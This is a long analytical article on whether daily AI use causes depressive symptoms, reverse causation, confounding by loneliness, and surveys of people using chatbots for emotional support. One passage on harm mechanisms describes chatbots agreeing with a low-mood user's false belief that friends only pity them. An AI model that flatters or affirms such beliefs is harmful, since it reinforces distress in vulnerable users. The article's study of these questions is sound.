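People tend to be bad at estimating their own use of technology. The meta-analysis *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons between what people reported and what their devices or accounts had recorded, mostly for phones and social media. The average correlation between the two was 0.38. The average self-report was within 5% of the average log in only 3 of 49 comparisons, and the other 46 were split evenly between overestimates and underestimates.

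Broad answer categories like those in the January survey may be more accurate than estimates in minutes. In *Wired to be connected?*, a small study of phone use, people who said they spent 10 to 20 minutes a day on Facebook averaged 24 minutes, and average use rose with each higher category. Individuals were still often wrong, with actual use in the 10-to-20-minute group ranging from 5 to 66 minutes.

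Random errors usually shrink an association, however, so bad measurement does not necessarily mean an exaggerated result. Suppose that 100 people use AI daily and 900 don't, and that 40% of the daily users and 25% of the others have high depression scores. Now suppose that 20 people in each group report the wrong category, regardless of their mood. The people who report daily use would then include 80 actual daily users, 32 of them with high scores, and 20 others, 5 of them with high scores. In total, 37% of them would have high scores, and the gap between the groups would fall from 15 percentage points to less than 12.

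If reports of AI use were as inaccurate as those Parry and colleagues reviewed, and the errors were entirely random, an observed correlation of 0.05 would correspond to a true one of about 0.13. Correcting for those errors would then make the correlation larger, the opposite of what Ellis expects.

Errors in reported AI use can create an association where none exists if they are related to mood. Suppose daily users were really no more depressed than anyone else. By a rough calculation from the published counts, the observed shares of 32.0% and 25.9% would then require about 160 people with high scores to report daily use when they used AI less often, while nobody with a low score did the same. That is 3% of the 5,485 high scorers. But if people misjudge their use by only one category, it is about three in ten of the high scorers who really used AI "multiple times a week".

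### Does low mood distort the answers?

Parry and colleagues could not determine whether the errors are random or systematic, but thought more of the existing studies pointed to systematic errors. *The role of depression in the discrepancy between estimated and actual smartphone use* (2021) directly supports Ferguson's claim. It compared 325 iPhone users' estimates of their use with their phones' records. Depression was more strongly associated with estimated use than with recorded use, and more strongly with overestimating than with underestimating.

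A study that Ellis co-wrote, *Quantifying Smartphone "Use"* (Shaw et al., 2020), gives less support to the objection. In it, 199 iPhone users estimated their daily screen time and then copied the recorded figures from their phones. PHQ-9 scores correlated at 0.19 with estimated screen time and 0.16 with recorded screen time, a difference that was not significant. Self-reports obscured an association between depression and the number of times people picked up their phones, with a correlation of −0.10 for estimated pickups and 0.17 for recorded ones, a significant difference. Pickups are arguably the closer parallel to the January survey, since it asked how often people used AI and not for how long.

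Measuring smartphone "addiction" with a questionnaire did inflate the association, giving a correlation of 0.41 with depression. Such questionnaires partly measure how people feel about their phone use, because they ask, for instance, whether people have tried and failed to cut down. Perlis and colleagues avoided that problem by simply asking how often people used AI.

Evidence from teenagers is mixed too. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, a study of 495 adolescents, found that internalising symptoms (such as anxiety and low mood) were associated with the social media use participants reported for the past year but not with the use their phones recorded. Ferguson would predict this, but as with the age groups, finding one association significant and the other not doesn't show that they differ. For externalising symptoms, such as aggression and rule-breaking,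 self-reports and phone records gave almost the same result.

*Measuring smartphone use* (2024), which compared survey answers with phone data, found that misreporting also varies with age, gender and education. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for all three, which should remove some of the resulting bias from the overall association. But the comparison between age groups could still be biased if middle-aged people misjudge their AI use differently from young adults.

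Ferguson has identified a real source of error, but the phone studies differ on how much it matters, and AI use may be easier or harder to remember than phone use. The little direct evidence on AI suggests that people misjudge what they use it for. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude to rank the ways they used it for personal questions, such as getting help with a decision or having a message edited. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent use, according to their chat histories. Those categories are much finer than "personal use, work and school", and the researchers did not test whether people knew how often they used AI.

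*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 101 recorded conversations among people above a similar depression cut-off and 106 among those below it. Everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, so the study could not compare daily users with people who never used it.

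## Harm, reverse causation or a shared cause

Even if everyone in the January survey had reported their AI use accurately, the results would not explain why daily users had more depressive symptoms. AI use might worsen mood, low mood might lead people to use AI, or something else, such as loneliness, might cause both. AI use and low mood might also reinforce each other.

Perlis and colleagues accept that their data fit harm and reverse causation equally well. David Ellis, a behavioural scientist at Bath, went further and told the Science Media Centre that harm, reverse causation and an unmeasured third factor were "equally plausible". That doesn't follow from the survey, because other evidence can make one explanation much more likely than the others even if they all fit the survey data equally well.

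### The same counts, read both ways

The published counts are arranged below. The last figure is approximate because between 100 and 200 people seem to have had no PHQ-9 score.

| | Score of 10 or more | Score below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily AI users | 688 | 1,464 |
| Everyone else | 4,797 | about 13,700 |

The table's rows show that 32.0% of daily users had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. Its columns show that 12.5% of people with these symptoms used AI daily, compared with about 9.6% of people without them. The first comparison sounds as if AI causes harm, and the second sounds as if unhappy people turn to AI. A newspaper could have reported, just as accurately, that people with these symptoms were 30% more likely to use AI every day (12.5/9.6 = 1.30).

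The odds ratio cannot show whether daily AI use leads to depressive symptoms or the reverse, because it is the same in both directions. Comparing daily users' odds of a high score with everyone else's gives (688/1,464) ÷ (4,797/13,700) = 1.34. Comparing high scorers' odds of daily use with everyone else's gives (688/4,797) ÷ (1,464/13,700), which is also 1.34. The published figure of 1.29 is lower because Perlis and colleagues adjusted and weighted it, but it does not show the direction of any effect either.

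Of the 2,152 daily users, 688 scored 10 or more, and either direction of causation could produce that number. If AI use is the only cause of the difference, about 557 daily users (25.9%) would have scored 10 or more anyway, and AI use pushed another 131 (6% of daily users) over the cut-off. If low mood is the only cause, about 528 of the 5,485 high scorers would have used AI daily anyway, and low mood led another 160 (3% of high scorers) to do so. Both explanations are plausible, and a mixture of the two would also fit the data.

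The association could hold even if AI makes people feel better. People who took a painkiller today are more likely to have a headache than people who didn't, because headaches lead people to take painkillers. If low mood leads people to use AI, and AI cheers them up slightly, daily users will still have more symptoms than other people.

The wording of the questions is only weak evidence of whether AI use or depressive symptoms came first. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, while the AI question was about how often people use AI in general, so many daily users probably had the habit before those two weeks began. But depression can last for months and come back, so an earlier episode could have started the habit.

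### How AI use could worsen mood

One possible mechanism is that AI takes the place of human contact. David Harley of the British Psychological Society pointed to older research on "displacement", in which digital activities replace healthier face-to-face ones such as socialising and sport. This could happen even to someone who never confides in a chatbot. A person who asks ChatGPT how to fix a tap might otherwise have rung a relative and talked for half an hour. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who gave up AI for two weeks turned to others for help with such tasks.

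Harley doubted that AI was displacing social activities, because the survey found no correlation between AI use and social media use. He thought that if AI displaced anything, it was more likely "reliance on our own consciousness". But the lack of a correlation is weak evidence about human contact. Perlis and colleagues did not report how much time people spent with others, and someone could stop calling friends without using social media any less.

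Chatbots may also do harm by agreeing with users. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes chatbots as often agreeable and affirming. Craig (2026), in *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here's Why*, reports that clinicians at Columbia University are studying how chatbots may reinforce harmful beliefs. If someone in a low mood writes that their friends only put up with them out of pity, a friend would probably object. A chatbot that tends to agree might accept this as fact and offer advice on coping with false friends, and the person might have the same conversation the next night.

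If AI use worsens mood, symptoms should rise after people start using AI more and fall after they cut down. The effect should be largest in people who use AI instead of seeing others, or who discuss their troubles with it.

Perlis seemed to lean towards harm for some users. He told NBC News that AI use was probably associated with no change or even a benefit for some people, but with "worsening of their mood" for others, according to *Using AI for advice or other personal reasons linked to depression*, 1001rss' repost of the NBC article. This is a reasonable guess, but the January survey measured each person's mood only once, so it could not show whether anyone's mood got worse.

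### How low mood could lead to AI use

Jaewon Lee, a social welfare researcher at Inha University in South Korea, makes the case for reverse causation in a commentary published in June 2026. Lee thinks people who are already depressed, withdrawn or unsure of themselves around others may use AI as a "low-demand substitute" for human feedback, advice or companionship. A chatbot is available at any hour, does not judge and never needs support in return.

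AI is also much easier to get than therapy. Nicholas Jacobson, who studies digital mental health at Dartmouth College, told NBC News that there are nowhere near enough providers to meet demand. Sunny Tang, a psychiatrist at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research in New York, told the news service HealthDay that people with symptoms may use AI to find help, to cope with loneliness or to feel that someone understands them.

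Low mood could also increase AI use in more ordinary ways. Tiredness and trouble concentrating are both on the PHQ-9, and a person who has them may ask AI to write an email or summarise a document when they would normally do it themselves. If this were common, both work use and personal use should be associated with symptoms.

Other surveys support the idea that distressed people seek out AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental health support. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had. Mass General Brigham's *study finds highly distressed students use ai for mental health* reports on 675 students at two institutions, 18% of whom had used AI for their mental health. Students with moderate or severe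 depression were about twice as likely to have done so.

These surveys are better evidence about the direction of causation than the January survey, because people who seek help with their mental health usually already have a problem. But the surveys don't show whether AI then made the problem better or worse, or whether these people used AI every day.

### Loneliness and other shared causes

Tang thought loneliness could be a major factor and mentioned remote work as one reason people feel isolated. Someone who moves to a new city and works from home might get lonely, which could lead them to talk to a chatbot and also make them feel low.

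Earlier illness is another possible shared cause, and the one that Perlis and colleagues mention. A person with a long-standing psychiatric condition may use AI to look up medication and also have more symptoms than average. Losing a job could have a similar effect. Someone out of work may be depressed about paying the rent and use ChatGPT every day to write cover letters, which they would probably have reported as "personal use" in the survey. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for household income, but not for employment, marital status or living alone.

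If a shared cause explains the association, the association should shrink when researchers measure that cause and adjust for it. In that case, persuading people to use less AI would not make them feel better.

### A vicious cycle

Jodi Halpern, who co-directs an ethics centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told NBC News that the influence "could go in either direction" or be "a vicious cycle". For example, a lonely person might spend an evening with a chatbot instead of calling a friend, feel lonelier the next day and go back to the chatbot.

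The psychologists Elizabeth Dunn and Dunnigan Folk found some support for such a cycle in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 2026 study of more than 2,000 adults over a year. But the two halves of the cycle appeared on different measures, and they urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. They also studied loneliness and social chatbot use, not depressive symptoms and AI use in general.

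A cycle in which depressive symptoms and AI use increase each other can level off. Suppose a one-point rise in someone's PHQ-9 score leads to enough extra AI use to add another 0.2 points, which then add 0.04 points, and so on. The total rise is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 points, so the cycle adds only 0.25 points to the original rise. The score would rise without limit only if each round added at least as much as the one before.

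The explanations predict different results in studies that follow people over time or ask them to change their habits:

| Explanation | After AI use increases | After mood drops | After people are asked to cut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use worsens mood | Symptoms rise | AI use stays the same | Symptoms fall |
| Low mood leads to AI use | Symptoms stay the same | AI use rises | Symptoms stay the same |
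| A shared cause, once accounted for | Symptoms stay the same | AI use stays the same | Symptoms stay the same |
| A vicious cycle | Symptoms rise | AI use rises | Symptoms fall |

The January survey tests none of these predictions. The team's second analysis, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, addressed the first column and found no rise in symptoms.

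### Personal use but not work use

Lee calls the result for personal use one of the most conceptually important findings in the paper, because it suggests that the purpose of AI use may matter at least as much as the technology. Lee divides personal use into three kinds. In instrumental use, people solve practical problems, such as planning a week of meals, or find information. In advisor-like use, they ask for guidance or reassurance about their own lives, for example by asking whether a partner's text message sounded cold. In companion-like use, they come back for conversation, validation or the sense that someone is there.

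Lee also distinguishes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can serve any of these purposes, from companion chatbots, which companies often design to keep people in an emotionally engaging relationship. A single question about "AI" covers both kinds, so Lee argues that researchers should not treat AI use as one exposure, like screen time.

Lee predicts that companion-like and emotionally validating use will have a stronger association with depression, loneliness and withdrawal than instrumental use, especially where AI replaces human contact instead of adding to it. Testing this would show which kinds of use deserve attention, but not what causes the association. Companion-like use should have the stronger association if chatbots harm the people who confide in them, but also if depressed or lonely people turn to chatbots for comfort.

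The January result has the same weakness. It is slight evidence against the idea that AI harms people whatever they use it for, and against remote work as the main shared cause, since remote workers presumably use AI for work. But the survey may have missed a small association.

Employment could also have hidden an association between using AI for work and depression. Most people who use AI for work have jobs, and people with jobs tend to be less lonely. *The impact of loneliness on depression, mental health, and physical well-being* (Akinyemi, Abdulrazaq and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a survey of 47,318 US adults, 55.6% of those who were rarely lonely had jobs, compared with 29.4% of those who were always lonely. If using AI at work made people slightly more depressed, the better mood of people with jobs could have offset this in the January results.

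### The concentration in midlife

The association was significant only among people aged 25 to 64. Lee thinks the pressures of midlife may make AI a convenient alternative to emotionally demanding conversations with other people. But the same pressures could make people depressed, and the depression could then lead them to use AI. The pressures could also cause low mood and AI use separately. For example, a parent who is looking after a sick mother may use AI every day to understand her prescriptions and be exhausted for reasons unrelated to AI.

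Lee also points out that if AI simply eroded people's social abilities, young adults, who are most used to communicating through screens, might have shown the strongest association. Loneliness as a shared cause doesn't easily explain the age pattern either. *Loneliness, Lack of Social and Emotional Support, and Mental Health Issues* (Bruss, Seth and Zhao, 2024) analysed a 2022 government survey of adults in 26 states and found that loneliness was most common among people aged 18 to 34, at 43.3%, compared with 27.8% among those aged 50 to 64. If lonely people of all ages were equally drawn to AI, there would be no obvious reason for the association to be strongest in midlife.

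Neither argument is strong here, because the survey had too few young daily users to show that the association was absent among them. Lonely people may also turn to different things at different ages, perhaps group chats or games at 20 and ChatGPT at 50. Lee thinks AI could partly make up for company that older people lose through bereavement, retirement or limited mobility. If so, benefits to some older users could offset harm to others.

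### Persistence after adjustment

The association remained after adjustment for demographic differences, so it is not just due to daily users being younger or more urban. But the adjustment was a fairly easy test, because some of those differences are associated with more depressive symptoms and others with fewer.

In the survey that Bruss and colleagues analysed, 27.0% of women and 15.1% of men had ever received a depression diagnosis from a health professional. The share was 32.0% for people with household incomes under $25,000 and 14.2% for those with $150,000 or more. Daily AI users were more often male and well off, which should have given them fewer symptoms than average. They were also younger, which should have given them more, since 26.4% of people aged 18 to 34 had a diagnosis, compared with 15.3% of those 65 and over. These differences partly cancel out, so the small change in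 the odds ratio, from 1.34 to 1.29, is not surprising.

Adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender and income does not rule out reverse causation. Comparing a depressed 40-year-old woman with another 40-year-old woman of the same income does not show whether she became depressed before or after she started using AI regularly.

### How strong a shared cause would have to be

Researchers can calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain an association away. The usual measure is the E-value, which comes from a formula that Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the E-value is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). With the approximate risk ratio of 1.20 for the January survey:

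1. 1.20 × (1.20 − 1) = 0.24.
2. The square root of 0.24 is 0.49.
3. 1.20 + 0.49 = 1.69, or about 1.7.

A confounder could therefore produce the whole association if it was 1.7 times as common among daily users as among everyone else and made a high PHQ-9 score 1.7 times as likely. A confounder with both figures below 1.7 could not. For common outcomes, Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, give the shortcut of using the square root of the odds ratio as the risk ratio. The square root of 1.29 is 1.14, which gives a slightly lower E-value of about 1.5.

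The two figures do not have to be equal. Let *a* be how many times as common the confounder is among daily users, and *b* how many times as likely it makes a high score. Ding and VanderWeele show that the confounder can explain away the association only if

*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1) ≥ 1.20.

Loneliness easily has a large enough *b*. After adjusting for demographic differences, Bruss and colleagues found that adults who felt socially isolated at least sometimes, whom they classed as lonely, were 2.4 times as likely as others to have ever been diagnosed with depression. They were also 3.0 times as likely to have had poor mental health on at least 14 of the past 30 days, which is closer to what the PHQ-9 measures.

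People who are lonely more often are more likely to have depression. Akinyemi and colleagues estimated the probability of a depression diagnosis at 9.7% for people who were never lonely, 30.6% for those who sometimes were and 50.2% for those who always were. In *Characterizing Loneliness and Health in US Adults*, based on a 2024 national survey, 30.4% of people who were usually or always lonely had serious psychological distress, compared with 2.4% of other people.

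If *b* is 2.4, the formula requires *a* to be at least 1.4. That minimum understates how much loneliness would be needed, because it would suffice only if every daily user were lonely. A more realistic calculation starts from the 32% of adults who were lonely in the survey that Bruss and colleagues used. If 32% of people who used AI less than daily were lonely, and lonely people were 2.4 times as likely to score 10 or more, the average risk in this group would be 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 2.4 = 1.45 times the risk of a person who is not lonely. For daily users' average risk to be 20% higher than that, about 53% of them would have to be lonely, or 48% if *b* were 3.0.

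That is a big gap, and it would have to exist between people of similar age, income and education. Loneliness could more easily explain part of the association. If 40% of daily users were lonely, daily users as a group would be about 8% more likely than others to have a high score, which is roughly two-fifths of the 20% to be explained. Earlier illness, unemployment and other shared causes could account for more, and Ding and VanderWeele's formula also applies to several confounders acting together. Perlis and colleagues report no measure of loneliness, so the actual gap in loneliness is unknown.

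The *b* of 2.4 may also be too high for this purpose, because only part of the link reflects loneliness causing depression. As Akinyemi and colleagues note, depression also makes people lonely.

A survey question about loneliness would not have solved the problem on its own. If AI use harms people partly by displacing human contact and making them lonelier, adjusting for loneliness would remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Inoue and colleagues describe the same dilemma in studies of exercise, where obesity may be a cause or a result of inactivity. When the order is unclear, researchers sometimes report results with and without the adjustment. To know which result to believe, they would need to know how lonely people were before they started using AI.

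## Other surveys and the purpose of use

In the January paper, Perlis and colleagues wrote that they had little earlier research to compare with theirs. More is now available from the United States, Europe, China and the United Arab Emirates, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers asked. Surveys of how much people use AI for any purpose have mixed results. Surveys about using AI for comfort, company or help with mental health mostly find that users are more distressed, but users would probably be more distressed even if AI helped them.

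### How often people use AI

Perlis and colleagues cite only one earlier survey of chatbot use and depression, in which Zhang, Li and colleagues studied 1,004 Chinese university students. According to the review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, 45.8% of the students used chatbots, mostly on one to three days a week. Moderate to severe depression was more common among users, and students who used chatbots more, or felt more dependent on them, had higher depression scores.

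*New Horizons in Higher Education* reports a similar result for 298 health sciences students at a private university in the United Arab Emirates. Of these students, 69.1% said they had used an AI chatbot at some point, and those who had were at higher odds of at least moderate depression and anxiety on the DASS-21, a questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress. But "ever used" is a crude measure because it groups someone who tried Snapchat's chatbot once with someone who talks to it every night.

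A much larger survey found no association. For *Beyond Frequency*, Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026) asked 3,283 university students, mostly in Guangxi in southern China, how often they used AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They measured depressive symptoms with the CES-D-10, a ten-question form about the past week. After adjustment for family background, year of study and university, a rise of one standard deviation in frequency of use went with a fall of 0.016 standard deviations in symptoms. With this many students, the margin of error is roughly 0.035 either way, so an association as strong as the January survey's correlation of about 0.05 would probably have been detected.

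The two results may still be compatible. Cao and colleagues asked only about AI use for study or work, and in the January survey neither work nor school use was significantly associated with symptoms. Most university students are also in the age group for which the January survey found no significant association. The students averaged 4.27 on a scale where 5 meant "almost every day", so the sample included few non-users for comparison.

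*Mapping generative AI use in the human brain* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) also found no significant correlation between general AI use and mental health, but it included only 222 students in China. A study of that size would usually fail to detect a correlation of 0.05.

All four samples consisted of students, so none can test the January finding that the association was concentrated among people aged 25 to 64.

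### What students use AI for

Cao and colleagues also let students tick any of eight purposes, which is much more informative than "personal use, work and school". Six of the eight were associated with either more or fewer symptoms. The table shows the five for which they report both the coefficient and the number of students who ticked the box. A standardised coefficient depends partly on how common a purpose is, so the last column converts each one into the approximate difference in symptoms between students who ticked the box and those who didn't.

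| Purpose | Students | Standardised coefficient | Difference in symptoms (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information search | 87.0% | −0.089 | −0.26 |
| Translation | 61.0% | −0.058 | −0.12 |
| Writing help | 65.6% | 0.060 | +0.13 |
| Programming or debugging | 17.4% | 0.057 | +0.15 |
| Chat or emotional companionship | 19.3% | 0.039 | +0.10 |

The sixth purpose, creative generation, went with slightly fewer symptoms (−0.048).

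These results don't fit the idea that emotional use is the whole problem. The differences for writing help and programming were at least as large as the one for companionship, although the margins of error overlap too much to rank the three. Lee had predicted that companion-like use would have a stronger association with depression than practical use. Debugging code with ChatGPT seems unlikely to make a student depressed. More likely, students who are behind with their work or on more stressful courses ask AI for help with assignments and also feel worse.

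The result for information search has a similar problem. Students who have lost interest in most things probably have fewer questions to ask, so the result may not mean that looking things up improves mood.

All eight purposes together explained only about 2% of the variation in symptoms. Agreement with the statement "When I cannot use AI, I feel anxious" had a much stronger association with symptoms (0.235) than any of the purposes did. But an anxious student is likely to agree with that statement and to score high on the CES-D-10, which includes a question about fear. Questionnaires about smartphone addiction have the same flaw.

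Cao and colleagues suggest that frequency had no overall association because two opposing tendencies cancelled out. Frequent users rated themselves as more skilled with AI and better able to judge its output, which was associated with fewer symptoms, but they were also more anxious without AI, which was associated with more symptoms. This explanation is possible, but confident students may rate all their skills highly, and the researchers' own checks showed that a weak unmeasured influence of this kind could explain the apparent benefit of skill.

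Wang and colleagues asked separately about functional use, such as finding information, and socio-emotional use, such as seeking companionship. Only socio-emotional use was correlated with depression, at 0.186. The sample was 222 students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.31. Only 6.8% of the students (about 15 people) often used AI for socio-emotional purposes. Functional use was correlated with social anxiety (0.142) almost as strongly as socio-emotional use was (0.148).

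Their most useful result for interpreting the January survey is that students who used AI more in general also used it more for practical tasks (a correlation of 0.459), but not much more for emotional ones (0.134). If the same is true of American adults, how often someone uses AI is a poor indicator of whether they confide in it. The January survey's "personal use" box doesn't show that either.

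### People who turn to AI for support

Allem and colleagues asked directly about emotional support in a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026. According to Wong's *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI* (2026), 34.1% had used an AI chatbot for mental health support at least once. *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Neuroscience News, 2026) links this use to more symptoms of depression and anxiety. A Russian summary, Хусаинов's *Треть молодых людей обращались к чат-ботам за психологической поддержкой*, adds that people who had used a chatbot for support in the past month were more likely to have marked symptoms, but no more likely than others to see a professional.

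*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. Participants came from an online panel, and the invitation mentioned mental health but not AI. They reported how many days in a typical week they used AI "to discuss or deal with your mental health concerns". On this measure, 638 respondents (35.3%) used it at least one day a week, though two-thirds of them did so on only one or two days.

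Ueda and colleagues measured distress with the PHQ-4, which has two questions on depression and two on anxiety. People above the cut-off for moderate symptoms had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for support. Their probability of doing so was roughly 43%, compared with 31% for others, which makes them about 40% more likely to use it. Suicidal thoughts in the past year were not associated with whether people used AI for support, but people who had them had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users, for example using it for at least an hour three or four days a week. This estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 1.49 to 3.95) because there were only 99 heavy users.

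The study that Gawel described, by the psychologist Dorit Hadar Shoval, has a similar result. What appears to be its preprint, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, reports that 29.3% of its 584 AI users sought support from AI, including 47.0% of those in severe distress. Distress was the main predictor. People who worry about being abandoned were also more likely to seek support from AI, largely because they were more distressed. People who are uncomfortable depending on others were less likely to seek it, even when distressed. This is some evidence against Lee's suggestion that withdrawn people use AI as an easy substitute for human company, although being withdrawn is not the same as disliking dependence.

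Users of companion chatbots show the same pattern. Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *Individual and well-being factors associated with social chatbot usage*, surveyed 5,663 adults in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland in autumn 2023. They asked about "chatbot friends" such as Replika or Snapchat's My AI, according to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists observe “striking” link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress*. The share of respondents who used one ranged from 8.7% in Ireland to 17.9% in Italy. Users were more distressed than non-users in all six countries, and lonelier in all but Finland and Ireland.

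Chatbot use was unrelated in all six countries to how often people saw friends, relatives or colleagues in person. If chatbots were replacing human friends on a large scale, users should have seen people less often. But chatbots in 2023 were far less capable than they are now, and most people who had tried one may have used it too little to affect their social lives.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, and compared them with one another rather than with non-users. Users with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use the app for companionship, and people who used it for companionship had lower well-being. This association was stronger among people who used the app intensively, told it more about themselves and had little support from other people.

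The evidence on loneliness is mixed, however. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, the 268 people who had no friend to confide in were, if anything, slightly less likely to use AI for support (odds ratio 0.80, from 0.59 to 1.07). The researchers had adjusted for depressive and anxiety symptoms, which may have removed part of the effect of loneliness.

### Why support users would be more distressed anyway

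A person with no mental health concerns would answer "0 days" to Ueda and colleagues' question. People who answer "one day" or more are therefore likely to be more distressed, whether the chatbot helped them, harmed them or had no effect.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people are distressed, and that 45% of the distressed and 30% of the others confide in a chatbot. There would be 345 users, of whom 135 (39%) are distressed, and 655 non-users, of whom 165 (25%) are distressed. Now suppose that the chatbot helps 27 of the 135 distressed users recover and harms nobody. That leaves 108 distressed users, or 31% of users, which is still more than the 25% of non-users. A survey taken then would find an odds ratio of 1.35, even though the chatbot had only helped. The association would disappear only if the chatbot helped 48 of the 135 recover, which is more than a third.

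An association between emotional-support use and distress is therefore very weak evidence of harm. A missing or reversed association would have been more surprising. The closest thing to one comes from Germany, in a survey of 2,500 people aged 16 to 39 for the German Foundation for Depression and Suicide Prevention. According to EAAD's *One in three younger people with depression uses AI for mental health*, a summary from the European Alliance Against Depression, 65% had discussed their mental health with a chatbot at some point, but only 56% of those with depression discussed their condition with one. The most likely explanation is that the two figures measure different things, since someone can discuss stress or a break-up with ChatGPT without ever mentioning their depression. (Neither figure matches the "one in three" in the headline.)

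### How common support use is

Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support range from about one in eight to two in three. The most careful ones come from two surveys of Americans aged 12 to 21. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) used panels recruited by random sampling of households, and asked whether people had sought advice or help from AI when "feeling sad, angry, or nervous". In early 2025, 13.1% had. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that the figure had risen to 19.2% by November. The highest US estimate comes from a George Mason University survey of 507 adults, described in Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*.

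| Source | Date | People | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | February–March 2025 | US, aged 12 to 21 | Ever, when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues | November 2025 | US, aged 12 to 21 | Ever, for mental health advice | 19.2% |
| Cao and colleagues | Published October 2026 | Chinese students | Chat or emotional companionship | 19.3% |
| Wong | Published November 2026 | US, aged 18 to 24 | Ever, for mental health support | 34.1% |
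| Ueda and colleagues | October 2025 | US, aged 18 to 49 | At least one day in a typical week | 35.3% |
| Open Minds | December 2025 | US adults | For stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 53.6% |
| EAAD | Undated | Germany, aged 16 to 39 | Ever discussed own mental health | 65% |

Figures are higher in surveys that count only people who already use AI. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 24% to 48.7% of users turned to AI for their mental health.

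Wording must explain some of this range, because "managing stress" covers far more than seeking advice when sad. How participants were recruited probably matters too. Together, the figures from Ueda and colleagues and from Wong imply that more Americans used AI for support every week in October 2025 than had ever done so a year later, which would be strange. The age groups differ, but people on a commercial survey panel are also likely to spend more time online than most.

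The increase among teenagers and young adults may be less dramatic than it looks. Many more of them had sought advice from AI by November than in early 2025, but the share of those users who did so at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. As a share of everyone surveyed, these monthly users hardly changed, from 8.6% in early 2025 to 8.2% in November.

Interpreting the January survey depends on how many of its daily AI users were using it for support. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, 53 people, or 2.9%, used AI for mental health concerns every day. If the same share of respondents did so in the January survey, they made up about 28% of its daily users. If 48% of this group scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, the share of all daily users with such scores would still have been 32.0% even if the other daily users were no more depressed than people who used AI less often.

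A minority of distressed people looking for support could therefore have produced the whole association. But 28% is probably too high, because Ueda and colleagues surveyed nobody over 49 and ran their survey half a year later. If support users were only 15% of daily users, two-thirds of them would have had to score 10 or more to produce it. The George Mason survey would suggest a much larger group, since about 15% of its respondents said they used chatbots for their mental health every day. That is more than the share of respondents in the January study who used AI daily for anything.

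### Why agreement does not settle the direction

When several surveys find the same association, it is less likely to be due to chance or to the makeup of one panel. Latikka's co-author Iina Savolainen told Dolan that the consistency across six countries was "striking". But low mood could lead people to use chatbots in all six countries. If it does, more cross-sectional surveys would find the same association even if chatbot use had no effect on mood.

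Perlis and colleagues predicted symptoms from AI use, and Ueda and colleagues did the reverse, because they had different questions in mind. Their choice of model is not evidence about the direction of any causal effect.

The same applies to mediation analysis, in which researchers test whether one factor affects another through a third. Cao and colleagues modelled a path from AI use to anxiety about losing access to it, and then to depressive symptoms. In the model that Zhang, Li and colleagues used, low resilience led to depression, which led to dependence on chatbots. *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students* models a path from depression to loneliness and then to AI companionship. With data from a single point in time, all of these models can fit well even if they assume the wrong causal direction. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their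 design cannot rule out reverse causation.

Asking people whether AI helped them doesn't solve the problem either. In both surveys of young Americans, over 90% of those who had sought advice from AI found it at least somewhat helpful, but people who found it useless may have stopped and forgotten they had tried it. In the German survey, 85% of users with depression called their conversations helpful, yet 53% reported more thoughts of self-harm or suicide after using AI. If both figures describe the same group, at least 38% gave both answers. Some of those who reported more of these thoughts may have had them because their depression was getting worse anyway.

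People's treatment history is the best clue in these surveys to whether mental health problems or AI use came first. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, people who used to see a mental health professional had 1.91 times the odds of using AI for support compared with people who never had. ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so many of these former patients probably had problems before they could discuss them with a chatbot. They may also be more willing to ask for help of any kind.

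Some people may also be using AI in place of professional care. Of the 511 AI users who had ever seen a professional, 145 said they had gone less often since they started using AI for support, 73 said more often and the rest reported no change. Most of those who went less often (118 of the 145) were no longer in treatment. Some may have stopped because they had a chatbot, and others may have turned to one after they got better, lost their insurance or fell out with their therapist. Among people still in treatment, more said their visits had increased (44) than decreased (27).

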